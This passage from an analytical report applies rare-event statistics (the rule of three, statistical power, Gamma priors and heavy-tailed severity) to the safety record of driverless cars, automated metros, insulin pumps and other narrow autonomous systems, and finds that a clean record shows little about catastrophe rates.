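A deeper problem is that no individual's lifetime record of serious crashes can show that they are among "the best human drivers". At the benchmark rate of 0.21 serious crashes per million miles, an average person who drives 900,000 miles in a lifetime would have about 0.2 of them, so most people never have one. An analyst could compare Waymo with a group of professional drivers instead, but that would need detailed mileage for the group, and Waymo says no public source has it even for taxis. It seems quite likely to me that the software beats nearly every human driver at avoiding serious crashes, but I can't show this by measurement, so Waymo passes the strict form of the third question only if given the benefit of the doubt.

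#### Fatal crashes

People have died in at least three crashes that involved a driverless Waymo car. In January 2025 a speeding Tesla hit a group of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed a man, according to Humanoid Liability's *waymo 2025 incident tracker*. In September 2025 a motorcyclist rear-ended a Waymo that was pulling off the road to park, landed in front of another car and later died in hospital, Understanding AI reports. In August 2026 a man died in Dallas after a car struck him and he then hit a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). There seem to have been no such deaths before 2025. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crash of a highly automated vehicle in the federal reports from July 2021 to December 2024.

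The Dallas death shouldn't be divided by the 271.3 million miles to get a death rate, because it happened after June 2026 and outside the five areas those miles cover. The United States has roughly 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, so ordinary traffic would produce about three deaths over the same distance. These counts are too small to say much about how Waymo compares with ordinary traffic, and an event with 100 deaths is far rarer than an ordinary fatal crash.

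One car probably could not cause such an event, though it might block a tunnel in front of a fuel tanker or send a full bus off a bridge. Understanding AI describes a milder case from October 2025, when a routing error sent a Waymo onto a San Francisco freeway that it was not qualified to use, and it stopped in the right lane. Another driver, trying to get around it, hit a pickup truck, which fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two of the truck's passengers complained of back pain. A fault across a whole fleet could more plausibly cause 100 deaths. In April 2026 the robotaxis of Apollo Go, Baidu's driverless service, stopped all over Wuhan, some of them on freeways, and several crashes seem to have followed. Driverless cars pass the fourth question mainly because of the risk of fleet-wide faults.

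### Miles, decisions, copies and designs

The right unit of exposure is one in which each unit carries about the same chance of the catastrophe. Here is the Waymo record in four units:

| Unit | Waymo through June 2026 | Suits a catastrophe that... |
|---|---|---|
| Mile | 271.3 million | one car could cause on any stretch of road |
| Decision | about 500 billion | could follow from any single choice |
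| Copy-year | about 4,500 | one car could cause, independently of the others |
| Design-year | about 6 | comes from a fault that all the cars share |

Miles are a good measure of exposure to ordinary crashes because these can happen almost anywhere, but not all miles carry the same risk. Hubbard (2026) found in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that Waymo now drives nearly half its miles without a passenger. An empty car can still kill a pedestrian, but it has no occupants who could be killed. Waymo's crash benchmarks also exclude freeways, where speeds are higher and a single collision can involve many more vehicles.

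I calculated the figure for decisions by assuming an average speed of 20 miles an hour and a system that revises its plan ten times a second. At that speed, 271.3 million miles take about 13.6 million hours, or 49 billion seconds, which gives roughly 490 billion revisions. Someone who wanted the record to look overwhelming could say that the software has made about half a trillion decisions without a catastrophe.

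Almost none of the half a trillion decisions in the record could have caused a catastrophe. Suppose that one mile in a million puts a car where its mistake could kill 100 people, such as beside a tanker in a crowded tunnel. (The figure is invented, and the true one may be much lower.) The record would then contain about 271 such miles. Each takes three minutes to drive and includes 1,800 decisions, but those decisions all concern the same situation, and a car that handles the first second correctly will probably handle the next. Counting each mile as roughly one chance of a catastrophe gives a few hundred chances in the whole record.

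The count shrinks even more for insulin pumps. An automated system measures the wearer's glucose and adjusts the dose about every five minutes, or about 105,000 times a year. Five million copy-years of use, a rough guess at the world total, would also contain about half a trillion decisions. But a pump can kill only the person wearing it. A hundred deaths in a day would require a fault that reached many pumps at once, most obviously through a software update, and each design gets only a few updates a year. If eight designs have had three updates a year for six years, there have been 144 opportunities for such a fault to spread.

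The right unit depends on how the catastrophe would happen. A metro train can carry a thousand people, so one copy could do all the damage, and copy-years make some sense. For cars and pumps, the danger comes mostly from shared faults, and a thousand extra copies running the same software add little evidence about those. Why copies fail together, and how much this reduces the evidence, needs a separate calculation. Design-years are the better main unit for this question, but copy-years are worth reporting too, as the figure an optimist would use.

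Design-years also have a serious defect because they ignore scale. The year 2020 counts as much as 2025 for Waymo, although its cars drove only 74,000 miles in 2020, slightly more than one car covers in a year. A fault that occurs once in a million miles had almost no chance of appearing that year. The planned expansion would make copy-years and design-years diverge further. With 20,000 cars, Waymo would add 4,500 copy-years in less than three months, as many as in its whole history through June 2026, but only about a quarter of a design-year.

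### The inventory

The inventory covers seven kinds of system that are often cited as examples of successful automation. Only the entry for driverless cars is based on published mileage, and only in part. The other entries are rough estimates that could easily be off by a factor of two.

| System | In service since | Independent designs | Copies in mid-2026 | Copy-years | Design-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
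| Driverless cars | 2020 | about 8 | 7,000 | 9,000 | 20 |
| Driverless metros | 1981 | about 9 | 3,000 trains | 40,000 | 200 |
| Trading algorithms | about 2000 | about 200 | 800 | 20,000 | 5,000 |
| Satellite collision avoidance | 2019 | 1 or 2 | 10,000 | 30,000 | 7 |
| Automated insulin delivery | 2016 | about 8 | 2 million | 5 million | 50 |
| Data-centre cooling | 2018 | about 2 | a few dozen | 200 | 10 |
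| Game engines | 1997 | dozens | tens of millions | hundreds of millions | hundreds |

And this is how they do on the test:

| System | Narrow | Acts without approval | Superhuman | Could cause 100 deaths in one event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless cars | yes | yes | better than typical | mainly through a shared fault |
| Driverless metros | yes | yes | probably better than typical | yes |
| Trading algorithms | yes | yes | in speed | no, but could cause a $10 billion loss |
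| Satellite collision avoidance | yes | yes | in volume of work | no, but could cause a $10 billion loss |
| Automated insulin delivery | yes | partly | better than typical | only through a shared fault |
| Data-centre cooling | yes | yes | probably | no |
| Game engines | yes | only within the game | yes | no |

After Waymo, the largest driverless service with a published figure is Apollo Go, which announced in February 2026 that it had passed 118 million driverless miles. At Waymo's 60,000 miles per car a year, that is about 2,000 copy-years. The rest of the total, from firms such as Pony.ai, WeRide, Zoox and the discontinued Cruise, is mostly guesswork. Teoh and colleagues note that companies other than Waymo publish little or no mileage and that the United States has no national requirement to report it. China doesn't publish crash data, and censors there remove posts about robotaxi crashes,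 according to the researcher Steven Shladover, quoted in Understanding AI. A cautious analyst might leave the Chinese fleets out, based on the previous section's reasoning about secret systems.

Driverless metros are the oldest entry. Kobe opened an automated line in 1981 and Lille followed in 1983. The world had more than 60 such lines by 2018 and has perhaps 100 now. Assuming about 30 trains a line, they have run for some 40,000 train-years in total. A handful of companies supply the control systems, so there are far fewer designs than lines. A disaster is possible. In May 2021 an automated train in Kuala Lumpur collided with one that a person was driving, injuring more than 200 people but killing none. Automated trains run closer together and more punctually than trains with drivers. It's harder to show that they are safer, because trains with drivers on modern lines also have automatic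 braking.

Trading algorithms react faster than any person can, but speed is only part of trading, and plenty of them lose money. They can't directly kill 100 people, so only the $10 billion threshold applies to them. A single firm usually has far less than that to lose. In 2012, the American firm Knight Capital lost about $440 million in 45 minutes because of faulty software and was nearly destroyed. A larger loss would have to spread through other traders' reactions. The estimate of 200 designs assumes one system per firm, and the estimate of 800 copies assumes that each firm runs on four markets. I'm not very confident in either number. The start date of 2000 also needs defending, because it leaves out the stock-market crash of October 1987, to which computerised selling strategies contributed. The second question excludes those strategies because people still placed many of the orders,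 though I recognise that this exclusion is convenient.

SpaceX's Starlink satellites have steered themselves away from predicted collisions since 2019, and no human team could plan so many manoeuvres by hand. A bad manoeuvre could start a chain of collisions and ruin a valuable orbit. The catastrophe would again be financial, and nearly all the years of service come from one design.

The US Food and Drug Administration approved the first automated insulin system, Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, in 2016. These systems keep glucose in the healthy range for more of the day than most wearers do on their own. Most are hybrids, which adjust the background dose automatically, even while the wearer sleeps, but the wearer still has to enter meals, so they are rated only "partly" autonomous.

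The last two entries add no exposure. In 2018, Google gave an AI system direct control of cooling in several data centres, within limits that operators set and could enforce. A failure might damage servers or take a service offline for a while, but it would be unlikely to cause 100 deaths or $10 billion in losses. Game engines have by far the most superhuman service in the inventory, but their exposure is zero.

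The inventory leaves out two large classes of systems for the reasons given in the previous section. Weapons are too secret, and most cockpit automation isn't superhuman. The record of cockpit automation also includes the two 737 MAX crashes.

### Strict, middle and broad totals

The totals below are this report's estimates through the middle of 2026. The strict total counts only systems that get a yes on all four questions. The middle total adds systems that are merely better than typical performers. The broad total also includes systems that take some instructions from a person but act unwatched for hours, and it accepts a lasting loss of $10 billion as an alternative to 100 deaths.

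| Total | Systems | Copy-years (range) | Design-years (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Waymo, with the benefit of the doubt | 4,500 (0 to 8,000) | 6 (0 to 10) |
| Middle | all driverless cars, driverless metros | 50,000 (6,000 to 75,000) | 220 (15 to 330) |
| Broad | the middle group plus insulin delivery, satellites and trading | 5 million (2 to 10 million) | 5,300 (1,000 to 10,000) |

The strict range starts at zero because nobody has shown that Waymo's cars drive better than the best people. The top of the range assumes that both Waymo's and Apollo Go's cars do. On the strictest reading, there may be no record at all of autonomous, superhuman narrow systems in a position to cause a catastrophe. The first premise of the argument from the record, that such systems have been in service for a considerable time, would then be false.

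Metros make up about nine-tenths of the middle total in design-years. If they fail the test for skill, or if a reader objects that rule-based train control from the 1980s is not evidence about modern AI, the total falls to about 20, which is why the bottom of the range is so low. I think the objection has some force, because a metro runs on a closed track with no pedestrians or junctions, and its designers could specify nearly every situation in advance.

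The broad total depends even more on one entry, trading algorithms, which supply about 95% of its design-years. The number of truly independent trading systems is the least certain figure in the inventory, and these systems count only toward the financial threshold. For the threshold of 100 deaths in one event, the broad total is about 270 design-years, barely more than the middle total. The record for any catastrophe measured in deaths is therefore shorter than the 500 system-years used earlier as an illustration. Insulin pumps supply nearly all of the copy-years, although no single pump could cause 100 deaths.

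Raising the threshold to 10,000 deaths removes most of the remaining record. No metro train carries 10,000 people, and a few thousand robotaxis could hardly kill that many in a day. Of the systems listed, only insulin delivery could plausibly cause 10,000 deaths, through a fault that overdosed a small share of its roughly two million wearers. That leaves about 50 design-years, all from one kind of medical device.

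The other big uncertainty is which systems to list. The list covers the examples people tend to bring up, and a full census of automation would be much longer. For example, the systems that shut down nuclear reactors in an emergency are narrow, act on their own and react faster than any operator. Counting them would add close to 20,000 reactor-years of service, though far fewer design-years. Whether they belong on the list depends on how much of a task a system must do better than people, and stopping a reactor is only a small part of running one.

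## Calculating the upper bound and the power of the record

Once an analyst has an exposure total, two short calculations show how strong the evidence from a clean record is. The upper bound is the highest catastrophe rate that is still plausible given the record. The power is the chance that the record would have contained a catastrophe if the rate had been high enough to matter.

### The rule of three

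With a constant rate λ, the chance of no catastrophe in T system-years is exp(−λT). This chance falls as λ rises, so at some rate a clean record would take more luck than an analyst is willing to assume. The usual convention puts that point at a chance of 5%. Setting exp(−λT) equal to 0.05 and taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives

λT = −ln(0.05) = 2.996, so λ ≈ 3/T.

This is the rule of three. After 500 system-years without a catastrophe, the upper bound is 3/500, or 0.6% a year.

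Hanley and Lippman-Hand proposed the rule to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). They counted patients instead of years: if none of n patients has a complication, the chance of that complication is at most about 3/n. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues applied the rule to keyhole surgery, where surgeons were reporting series of operations with no deaths or even no complications. No patient in the published series they examined had died or lost a limb because of an injury to a major blood vessel, but the upper limit on that risk ranged from 0.4% to 12% across the series. Eypasch and colleagues thought it premature, or even irresponsible, to call keyhole removal of the appendix the method of choice based on a single study.

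For separate trials, such as operations, there is an exact version. If each of n trials has a chance p of the event, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If none of 20 patients has the event, the exact upper limit on its probability is 14%, and the rule of three gives 15%. Eypasch and colleagues recommend the rule for more than 30 patients. Time in service is continuous, so 3/T needs no correction even when T is small, but it limits a rate rather than a probability. After six years without a catastrophe, the upper bound is 0.5 catastrophes a year. At that rate, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a given year is 1 − exp(−0.5), or 39%. The exact formula also gives 39% for six trials.

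A different level of confidence only changes the number on top:

| Confidence | Multiplier | Bound after 500 clean system-years |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.14% a year |
| 90% | 2.30 | 0.46% a year |
| 95% | 3.00 | 0.60% a year |
| 99% | 4.61 | 0.92% a year |

### How to read a 95% bound

The 95% describes how often the method works. If analysts calculated upper bounds this way from many records (using larger multipliers when events had occurred), at least 95% of the bounds would lie above the true rate. A bound of 0.6% doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 0.6%, because calculating that probability requires a prior. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using 95% bounds to be conservative can backfire in later decisions.

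The bound is an upper limit on the risk, not a best estimate. Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, treat it as a worst case and suggest 2/(5n) as a single figure for the risk, which they chose to keep the largest expected error small. For 500 system-years that is 0.08% a year, less than a seventh of the bound. In their example, a hospital changes its treatment of sepsis and then has no preventable deaths among 50 patients, when the national rate is 1%. The rule of three gives a limit of 6%, while their formula gives 0.8%, and they take this to suggest that the change reduced the risk. The evidence is too weak to support that conclusion, because if the risk had stayed at 1%, the chance of no preventable deaths among 50 patients would still have been about 60%.

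Their warning about adding bounds together is more useful. Suppose ten designs have each run for 50 years without a catastrophe. Each has an upper bound of 6% a year, and these bounds add up to 0.6 catastrophes a year. But if all ten designs have the same rate, the 500 pooled years give a bound of 0.6% a year for each, or 0.06 catastrophes a year in total. The first total is ten times too high because it assumes that every design's true rate is at its upper bound and that all ten avoided a catastrophe by luck.

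Iwasaki and Yoshida (2005), in *Statistical Inference for the Occurrence Probability of Rare Events*, state the rule in a form that is harder to misread. After no events among n patients, they write, it would be quite possible to see three among the next n. Likewise, a record of 500 system-years without a catastrophe is barely compatible with a rate that would produce three in the next 500.

### Several kinds of catastrophe

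An analyst may want to keep different kinds of catastrophe apart, such as a tunnel fire, a metro collision and a faulty update to insulin pumps, and still have a bound that holds for every kind that has not yet happened. Calculating a separate 95% bound for each kind isn't enough, because each bound has its own chance of being wrong. Colombi, Beraha and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design*, start from a standard correction. With M known kinds of event, n observations and a total error chance of α, a safe bound is

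ln(M/α)/n.

With one kind and α = 0.05, this is the rule of three. With ten kinds, the multiplier rises from 3 to 5.3, and the bound for 500 system-years rises from 0.6% to 1.1%. With 100 kinds, the multiplier is 7.6 and the bound is 1.5%. The multiplier grows slowly, which helps if you have to guess how long the list should be.

Colombi and colleagues prove that if the number of kinds of event has no limit, no useful bound chosen in advance from n and α alone can be valid. However high the bound, there could be so many kinds with probabilities just above it that a few would fail to appear by chance. This seems to be a problem for narrow AI, since nobody can list every way it might go wrong.

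The problem disappears when the record is completely clean, because a world with that many likely kinds of catastrophe would have produced some of the others. The rule of three then applies to the total rate of all kinds together, including those nobody thought of, and no single kind can be more frequent than the total. The correction matters when some kinds have happened and the analyst wants to reason about the rest, as when the record includes cockpit automation, with its two 737 MAX crashes.

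### Power

A clean record is good evidence against a given catastrophe rate only if a catastrophe would probably have turned up at that rate. The power of a record is the chance that it would have contained at least one:

power = 1 − exp(−λT).

In *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure*, Mao (2026) unintentionally ran an experiment with too little statistical power. Three small language models repeated a simple task that used a software tool, and the test program made the tool fail at random with a probability that Mao had set, from 0.2 down to 0.0001. At the three lowest settings, 0.001 and below, no failures occurred in any of 90 batches of trials. The true failure rate was above zero, because Mao had set it, but there were too few trials to detect it. A second experiment had to force failures to get data on them.

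Here is the power of 500 system-years against three rates, along with the exposure needed to do better:

| Catastrophes per system-year | Power of 500 system-years | System-years for 80% power | System-years for 95% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99% | 161 | 300 |
| 0.001 | 39% | 1,610 | 3,000 |
| 0.0001 | 5% | 16,100 | 30,000 |

The last column applies the rule of three in reverse, dividing 3 by each rate to get the number of system-years needed for 95% power against that rate. A record of that length with no catastrophes has a 95% upper bound equal to the same rate. Lowering the bound to 0.001 takes 3,000 system-years, six times the length of the illustrative record.

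Power is more useful than the bound for testing the claim that a catastrophe would probably have happened by now, because the person making the claim has to name a rate to calculate it. That should be the lowest rate that would justify the strictest rules. If the rate is 0.001, the power is 39%, which is too low for the clean record to be strong evidence against that rate.

### Bounds for the strict, middle and broad totals

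The three totals from the inventory give very different bounds. The next table uses design-years and splits the broad total in two because the trading algorithms and satellites in it count only toward the $10 billion threshold. The fifth column gives the bound multiplied by the approximate number of designs now in service.

| Total | Design-years | 95% bound per design-year | Designs in service | At the bound, one catastrophe every... | Power against 0.001 |
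|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 6 | 50% | 1 | 2 years | 0.6% |
| Middle | 220 | 1.4% | 17 | 4 years | 20% |
| Broad, deaths only | 270 | 1.1% | 25 | 4 years | 24% |
| Broad, deaths or $10 billion | 5,300 | 0.06% | 225 | 8 years | 99.5% |

The strict total rules out almost nothing. It could be as low as zero system-years, and zero exposure gives no upper bound on the catastrophe rate. Even if Waymo's software counts as superhuman, a clean record of six design-years is compatible with a catastrophe every two years. Nobody seriously expects catastrophes that often, but that is because of what we know about cars and roads rather than because of the record.

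The middle total ranges from 15 design-years, which gives a bound of 20% a year, to 330, which gives 0.9%. None of these totals gives the record much power against a rate of 0.001. If all 17 designs stay in service and no new ones arrive, the middle record will reach 80% power in about 80 years and 95% power in about 160.

Only the last row has good power, and nearly all of that power comes from the guess that there are 200 independent trading systems. At 1,000 design-years, the bottom of the broad range, power against a rate of 0.001 per design-year falls to 63%. Someone who trusts the larger number of design-years can reasonably conclude that narrow systems in general don't cause $10 billion losses at that rate, but this conclusion is mostly about trading and is weak evidence about driverless cars.

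Copy-years give much lower bounds on the yearly rate per copy than design-years give per design: 0.07% for the strict total, 0.006% for the middle and 0.00006% for the broad. But there are far more copies than designs. The middle total covers about 10,000 cars and trains now in service, so a bound of 0.006% per copy allows 0.6 catastrophes a year. That is a weaker guarantee than the bound from design-years, which allows one every four years.

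The cause is recent growth. The middle total of 50,000 copy-years equals only five years of service at the present number of copies, while 220 design-years equal about 13 years at the present number of designs. For all the systems in service together, the upper bound on catastrophes per calendar year is 3 divided by the length of the record in years at the present scale. A fleet that has just expanded has a short record by this measure, however many copies it contains. The two million insulin pumps in the broad total shorten its record to two and a half years, so the upper bound is more than one catastrophe a year.

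### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation has the best-known numerical target for automatic systems, which is one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that this number comes from a target of less than one accident per 10 million hours for all of an aircraft's systems together. If a large aircraft is assumed to have 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, each condition is allowed a hundredth of that rate, or one accident per billion hours.

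Showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below one in a billion hours takes 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 system-years of continuous running at 8,766 hours per year. The bound from 500 system-years is nearly 700 times that target, and the bound from the middle total is about 1,600 times it. A fairer comparison for a whole car or train is the target for all of an aircraft's systems together. Showing that a system meets that target takes about 3,400 system-years, which is still 16 times the middle total.

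Regulators approve aircraft before such a record exists. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its guidance on the relevant safety rule, combines calculated probabilities with qualitative analysis and describes its methods as supplementing engineering and operational judgement. The rule exempts some equipment for evacuating passengers because evacuations vary so much that nobody can determine the probability of a failure condition. For this equipment the FAA accepts specific design features or reliability demonstrations instead.

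In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) explain why testing cannot supply the missing years. They first explain why software can have a failure rate even though it doesn't wear out. A fault in a program causes a failure only when certain inputs arrive, and inputs arrive in an unpredictable order, so the failures look random from outside. If each input has the same small chance of triggering a failure, the failures follow the same exponential formula used here.

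Butler and Finelli then consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Its average time to failure is about 10 billion hours. The first failure would take 1.14 million years on average to appear in a test of one copy, or 114 years in a test of 10,000 copies. They add that budgets for testing expensive flight systems rarely cover more than ten copies.

One way around this is to fix each bug found in testing, plot how the failure rate falls and extrapolate. In data that Butler and Finelli took from an earlier experiment, one program's chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. Extending the trend, they calculated that the program would reach the aviation target after 23 fixes. But the later bugs show up so rarely that finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years of running. Across the six programs in the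 experiment, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

Faster testing helps when a system receives inputs slowly. A flight control computer processes about ten inputs a second, so its testing can't be sped up much. A system with one input a day could complete its testing in about 16 months at ten tests a second. An insulin pump that adjusts the dose every five minutes would take about 380 years on one computer at the same rate. A thousand computers could now do that in five months, although the result would depend on how closely the simulated patients resembled real ones.

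Part of the argument also no longer holds for large fleets. Two million insulin pumps accumulate 10 billion hours in about seven months, so ordinary use can now reveal even extremely rare faults that affect one pump at a time. It is much less likely to reveal a fault that all the pumps share, because their hours are then far from independent.

Butler and Finelli also show how a long clean test can mislead. In their example, two versions of a program each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the versions fail independently, they will fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If the true figure were once in 10 million, a 100-year test would still have about a 92% chance of showing no joint failure. The engineers might take this as confirmation of the lower rate, which they had calculated by assuming independence. But by the rule of three, 100 years without a joint failure support an upper bound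 of only about one in 290,000 hours.

The paper ends with a choice between two unattractive options, accepting a reliability target that testing can reach or giving up on measuring reliability by experiment. Aviation has kept its target and relied on analysis to meet it. That may well be sensible, but the billion-hour figure is then an engineering judgement about a design and its possible faults, and few systems have a clean record long enough to confirm it.

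### 275 million miles without a death

The same arithmetic became well known in the debate on self-driving cars through Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND. In 2013 American traffic killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. Kalra and Paddock asked how far autonomous cars would have to drive without a single death to show, with 95% confidence, that their rate was no higher. If R is the chance of getting through one mile without a death and C is the level of confidence, the distance is

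n = ln(1 − C)/ln(R).

With R = 0.9999999891 and C = 0.95, this gives 275 million miles. The rule of three gives the same answer, since 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million is about 275 million. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's test fleet at the time had 55 cars and had covered about 1.3 million miles.

Kalra and Paddock call this a lower limit because it assumes that nobody dies. Estimating the death rate to within 20% takes about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that means 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years of driving for the same hundred cars. They concluded that developers could not prove the cars safe by test-driving them before selling them. They also noted that the car industry sometimes accepts 50% confidence for components, which would cut the 275 million miles to about 64 million.

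Fleets have since grown much faster than in the report's examples. Waymo had driven 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026, just short of the required distance, and has since passed it. But at least two people had died by the end of that month in crashes involving its cars, and the human rate counts every death regardless of blame. With two deaths, the multiplier rises from 3 to 6.3 and the required distance rises to about 580 million miles. Waymo could cover that within a few years, so the pessimism of 2016 is becoming outdated for ordinary fatal crashes.

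It still holds for a crash that kills at least a hundred people. If a fleet drives 275 million miles without one, the upper bound is 1.09 such crashes per 100 million miles. Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, and if cars of this kind did all that driving, the bound would allow about 33,000 such crashes a year. To lower the bound to one a year, the fleet would have to drive 9 trillion miles without such a crash, which would take about 43,000 years at Waymo's pace in June 2026.

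A fleet can drive far enough to measure common events but not nearly far enough to measure rare ones. Good results on ordinary crashes don't make up for the missing distance unless the rare events have the same causes. Braking promptly for pedestrians prevents many single deaths, but it doesn't prevent a faulty update from stopping thousands of cars on freeways at once.

In a December 2025 post to the mailing-list thread *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a safety researcher defends such calculations as a check on excessive optimism. The researcher argues that if a claim fails even when every mile counts fully as evidence, it will certainly fail under realistic conditions. But the researcher considers it more realistic to ask how much the driving adds to existing confidence, because nobody develops an autonomous car without taking many precautions.

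### The long peace and the size of the worst event

There have been few very large wars between states since 1945, a period historians call the long peace. *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2018) tested whether this could be luck. As with the record of narrow systems, the quiet period might reflect a real improvement or only chance, but wars have a long earlier history for comparison.

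*On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) covers 95 wars that began between 1823 and 2003, one every 1.91 years on average. It defines a large war as one in the deadliest quarter, meaning at least 26,625 battle deaths. There were 19 large wars from 1823 to 1939, or one every 6.2 years, and five from 1940 to 2003, or one every 12.8 years.

Clauset then simulated histories in which nothing had changed, keeping the real starting dates and giving each war a size drawn at random from the historical sizes. About 62% of these histories contained a stretch at least as long and as peaceful as the one since 1940. He also projected the postwar pattern forward and found that it would have to last another 100 to 140 years to stand out from the simulations at the usual 5% level. If there were no large wars after 2003, it would stand out only a few decades sooner. In an account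 from the University of Colorado Boulder (2018), he compares the problem to flipping a coin, seeing rather few heads and asking how long the pattern must continue before it looks unusual.

The 62% is high partly because the test counts a quiet stretch wherever it falls in the simulated history. The chance is lower for a period fixed in advance. At the dataset's average rate, about 8.5 large wars would be expected in 64 years, and the chance of five or fewer is about 15% if wars occur independently. That is still too high to rule out luck by the usual standard.

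Failing to rule out luck doesn't show that luck was the cause. Clauset acknowledges that a sample with so few large wars has low power, and he concludes only that any change in the underlying risk cannot have been dramatic. He told Nautilus that a model with more information, such as who fought and why, might detect a change sooner. The relative peace is weak evidence of improvement, because on the same simple calculation, five large wars in 64 years are about twice as probable if the rate halved as if it stayed the same. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of forecasting methods, therefore goes too far in maintaining that a few decades of relative peace mean nothing statistically.

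The result also depends on the unit. Spagat and van Weezel, in *On the decline of war*, replied to Clauset by measuring battle deaths per 100,000 of world population, which they consider the right unit for the risk to a random person. Clauset objects to such measures because population has grown so much that dividing by it nearly always creates an apparent decline.

Wars also show that rare, very severe events can account for most of the expected harm. Clauset found that the sizes of wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths fit a power law, in which the probability of a war with x deaths is proportional to x^−1.53. With this exponent, wars at least ten times as deadly are only about 3.4 times as rare. Each tenfold range of sizes therefore contributes about three times as many expected deaths as the range below it. The mathematical average is infinite as a result, although in practice the number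 of people alive limits the deaths.

Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed. As an illustration, Clauset imagines that American heights followed a power law but kept their real average of about 1.7 metres. Some 180 million people would be 17 centimetres tall, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone walking along a line of these people would pass many short ones and might feel confident about the average before reaching the tallest person.

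This is a problem for the rule of three because the rule bounds only the rate of catastrophes. Expected harm is that rate multiplied by the average harm per catastrophe, and a record with no catastrophes contains no data on how severe they would be. The following table combines the bound of 0.6% a year, from 500 system-years without a catastrophe, with different assumptions about severity. The last three rows use the exponent for wars, start at 100 deaths and count anything above the maximum as the maximum.

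| Assumption about severity | Average deaths per catastrophe | Expected deaths per system-year at the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Every catastrophe kills exactly 100 | 100 | 0.6 |
| Heavy tail, at most 10,000 deaths | about 1,700 | about 10 |
| Heavy tail, at most 1 million deaths | about 16,000 | about 100 |
| Heavy tail, at most 8 billion deaths | about 1.1 million | about 6,600 |

The same clean record is compatible with every row, although expected deaths differ by a factor of about 11,000. Nothing suggests that accidents with narrow systems have the same distribution as wars, and most probably have a much thinner tail. But the argument for a thinner tail has to be based on what the system controls and how many people it can reach. An accident with one metro train could kill at most about a thousand passengers, while a faulty update to insulin pumps could kill up to about two million wearers.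 An equally low accident rate should therefore be much less comforting for pumps.

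## Estimating the rate with Bayesian methods

Bayesian methods give the probability that the catastrophe rate is high or low, which is what someone deciding on an exemption would like to know. The upper bound and the power of a record don't give this probability, because both start from a given rate and measure how surprising a clean record would be. But Bayesian methods need a prior, which is the probability distribution that an analyst assigns to the rate before looking at the record. Bayes' theorem combines the prior with the record to produce a posterior, the distribution that the analyst should hold afterwards.

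### Updating a Gamma prior

Analysts often use a Gamma distribution for an unknown rate because it keeps the arithmetic short. It has two parameters, a and b, and a mean of a/b. Roughly, a works like the number of catastrophes in an imaginary earlier record, and b like the number of system-years in it. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, derive the update for software that has run without failing:

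1. Under a Gamma(a, b) prior, the probability density of each rate λ is proportional to λ^(a−1) × exp(−bλ).
2. If the rate is λ, the chance of no catastrophe in T system-years is exp(−λT).
3. Multiplying the two gives λ^(a−1) × exp(−(b+T)λ), which is the Gamma(a, b+T) distribution.
4. Averaging exp(−λt) over that posterior gives the chance of no catastrophe in a further t system-years: ((b+T)/(b+T+t))^a.

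A record without catastrophes therefore adds its length to b and does not change a. Suppose an analyst starts with Gamma(1, 1000), which has a mean of one catastrophe per 1,000 system-years. After 500 system-years without one, the posterior is Gamma(1, 1500), and the mean falls to one per 1,500 system-years. The chance of a catastrophe in the next 500 system-years is then 1 − 1500/2000, or 25%. Without the record, it would have been 33%.

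### Priors meant to express ignorance

An analyst with no firm opinion might want a prior that adds no information to the data. Two common choices are the flat prior, which gives equal probability to ranges of equal width, and the Jeffreys prior, which comes from a formal rule and puts more weight on low rates. Both are limiting cases of the Gamma distribution with b = 0, so the posterior depends only on a and the length of the record.

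| | Flat prior (a = 1) | Jeffreys prior (a = ½) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rate after T clean system-years | 1/T | 0.5/T |
| 95% upper bound | 3.0/T | 1.9/T |
| Chance of a first catastrophe in another T | 50% | 29% |
| Chance of a first catastrophe in another 9T | 90% | 68% |

After 500 system-years without a catastrophe, the 95% upper bound on the catastrophe rate is 0.6% a year with the flat prior and 0.38% with the Jeffreys prior. The flat prior gives the same bound as the rule of three, but anyone who accepts the prior can read the 95% as the probability that the rate lies below the bound.

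Few other priors of this kind agree with the rule. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009) found in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions* that, for separate trials, only the flat prior and a less familiar one named after Zellner do, and they favour the flat one. They also reject a popular extension of the rule, which treats three as a reasonable upper limit on the number of events in a future sample. With a flat prior, the chance of more than three catastrophes in another T system-years is 1 in 16, slightly over 5%, so the 95% limit is four. The future count is less certain than the rate because it also depends on luck.

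Setting both a and b close to zero, which might seem to assume even less, does not work when there have been no failures. Littlewood and Strigini tried it and found that the posterior probabilities then don't add up to 1.

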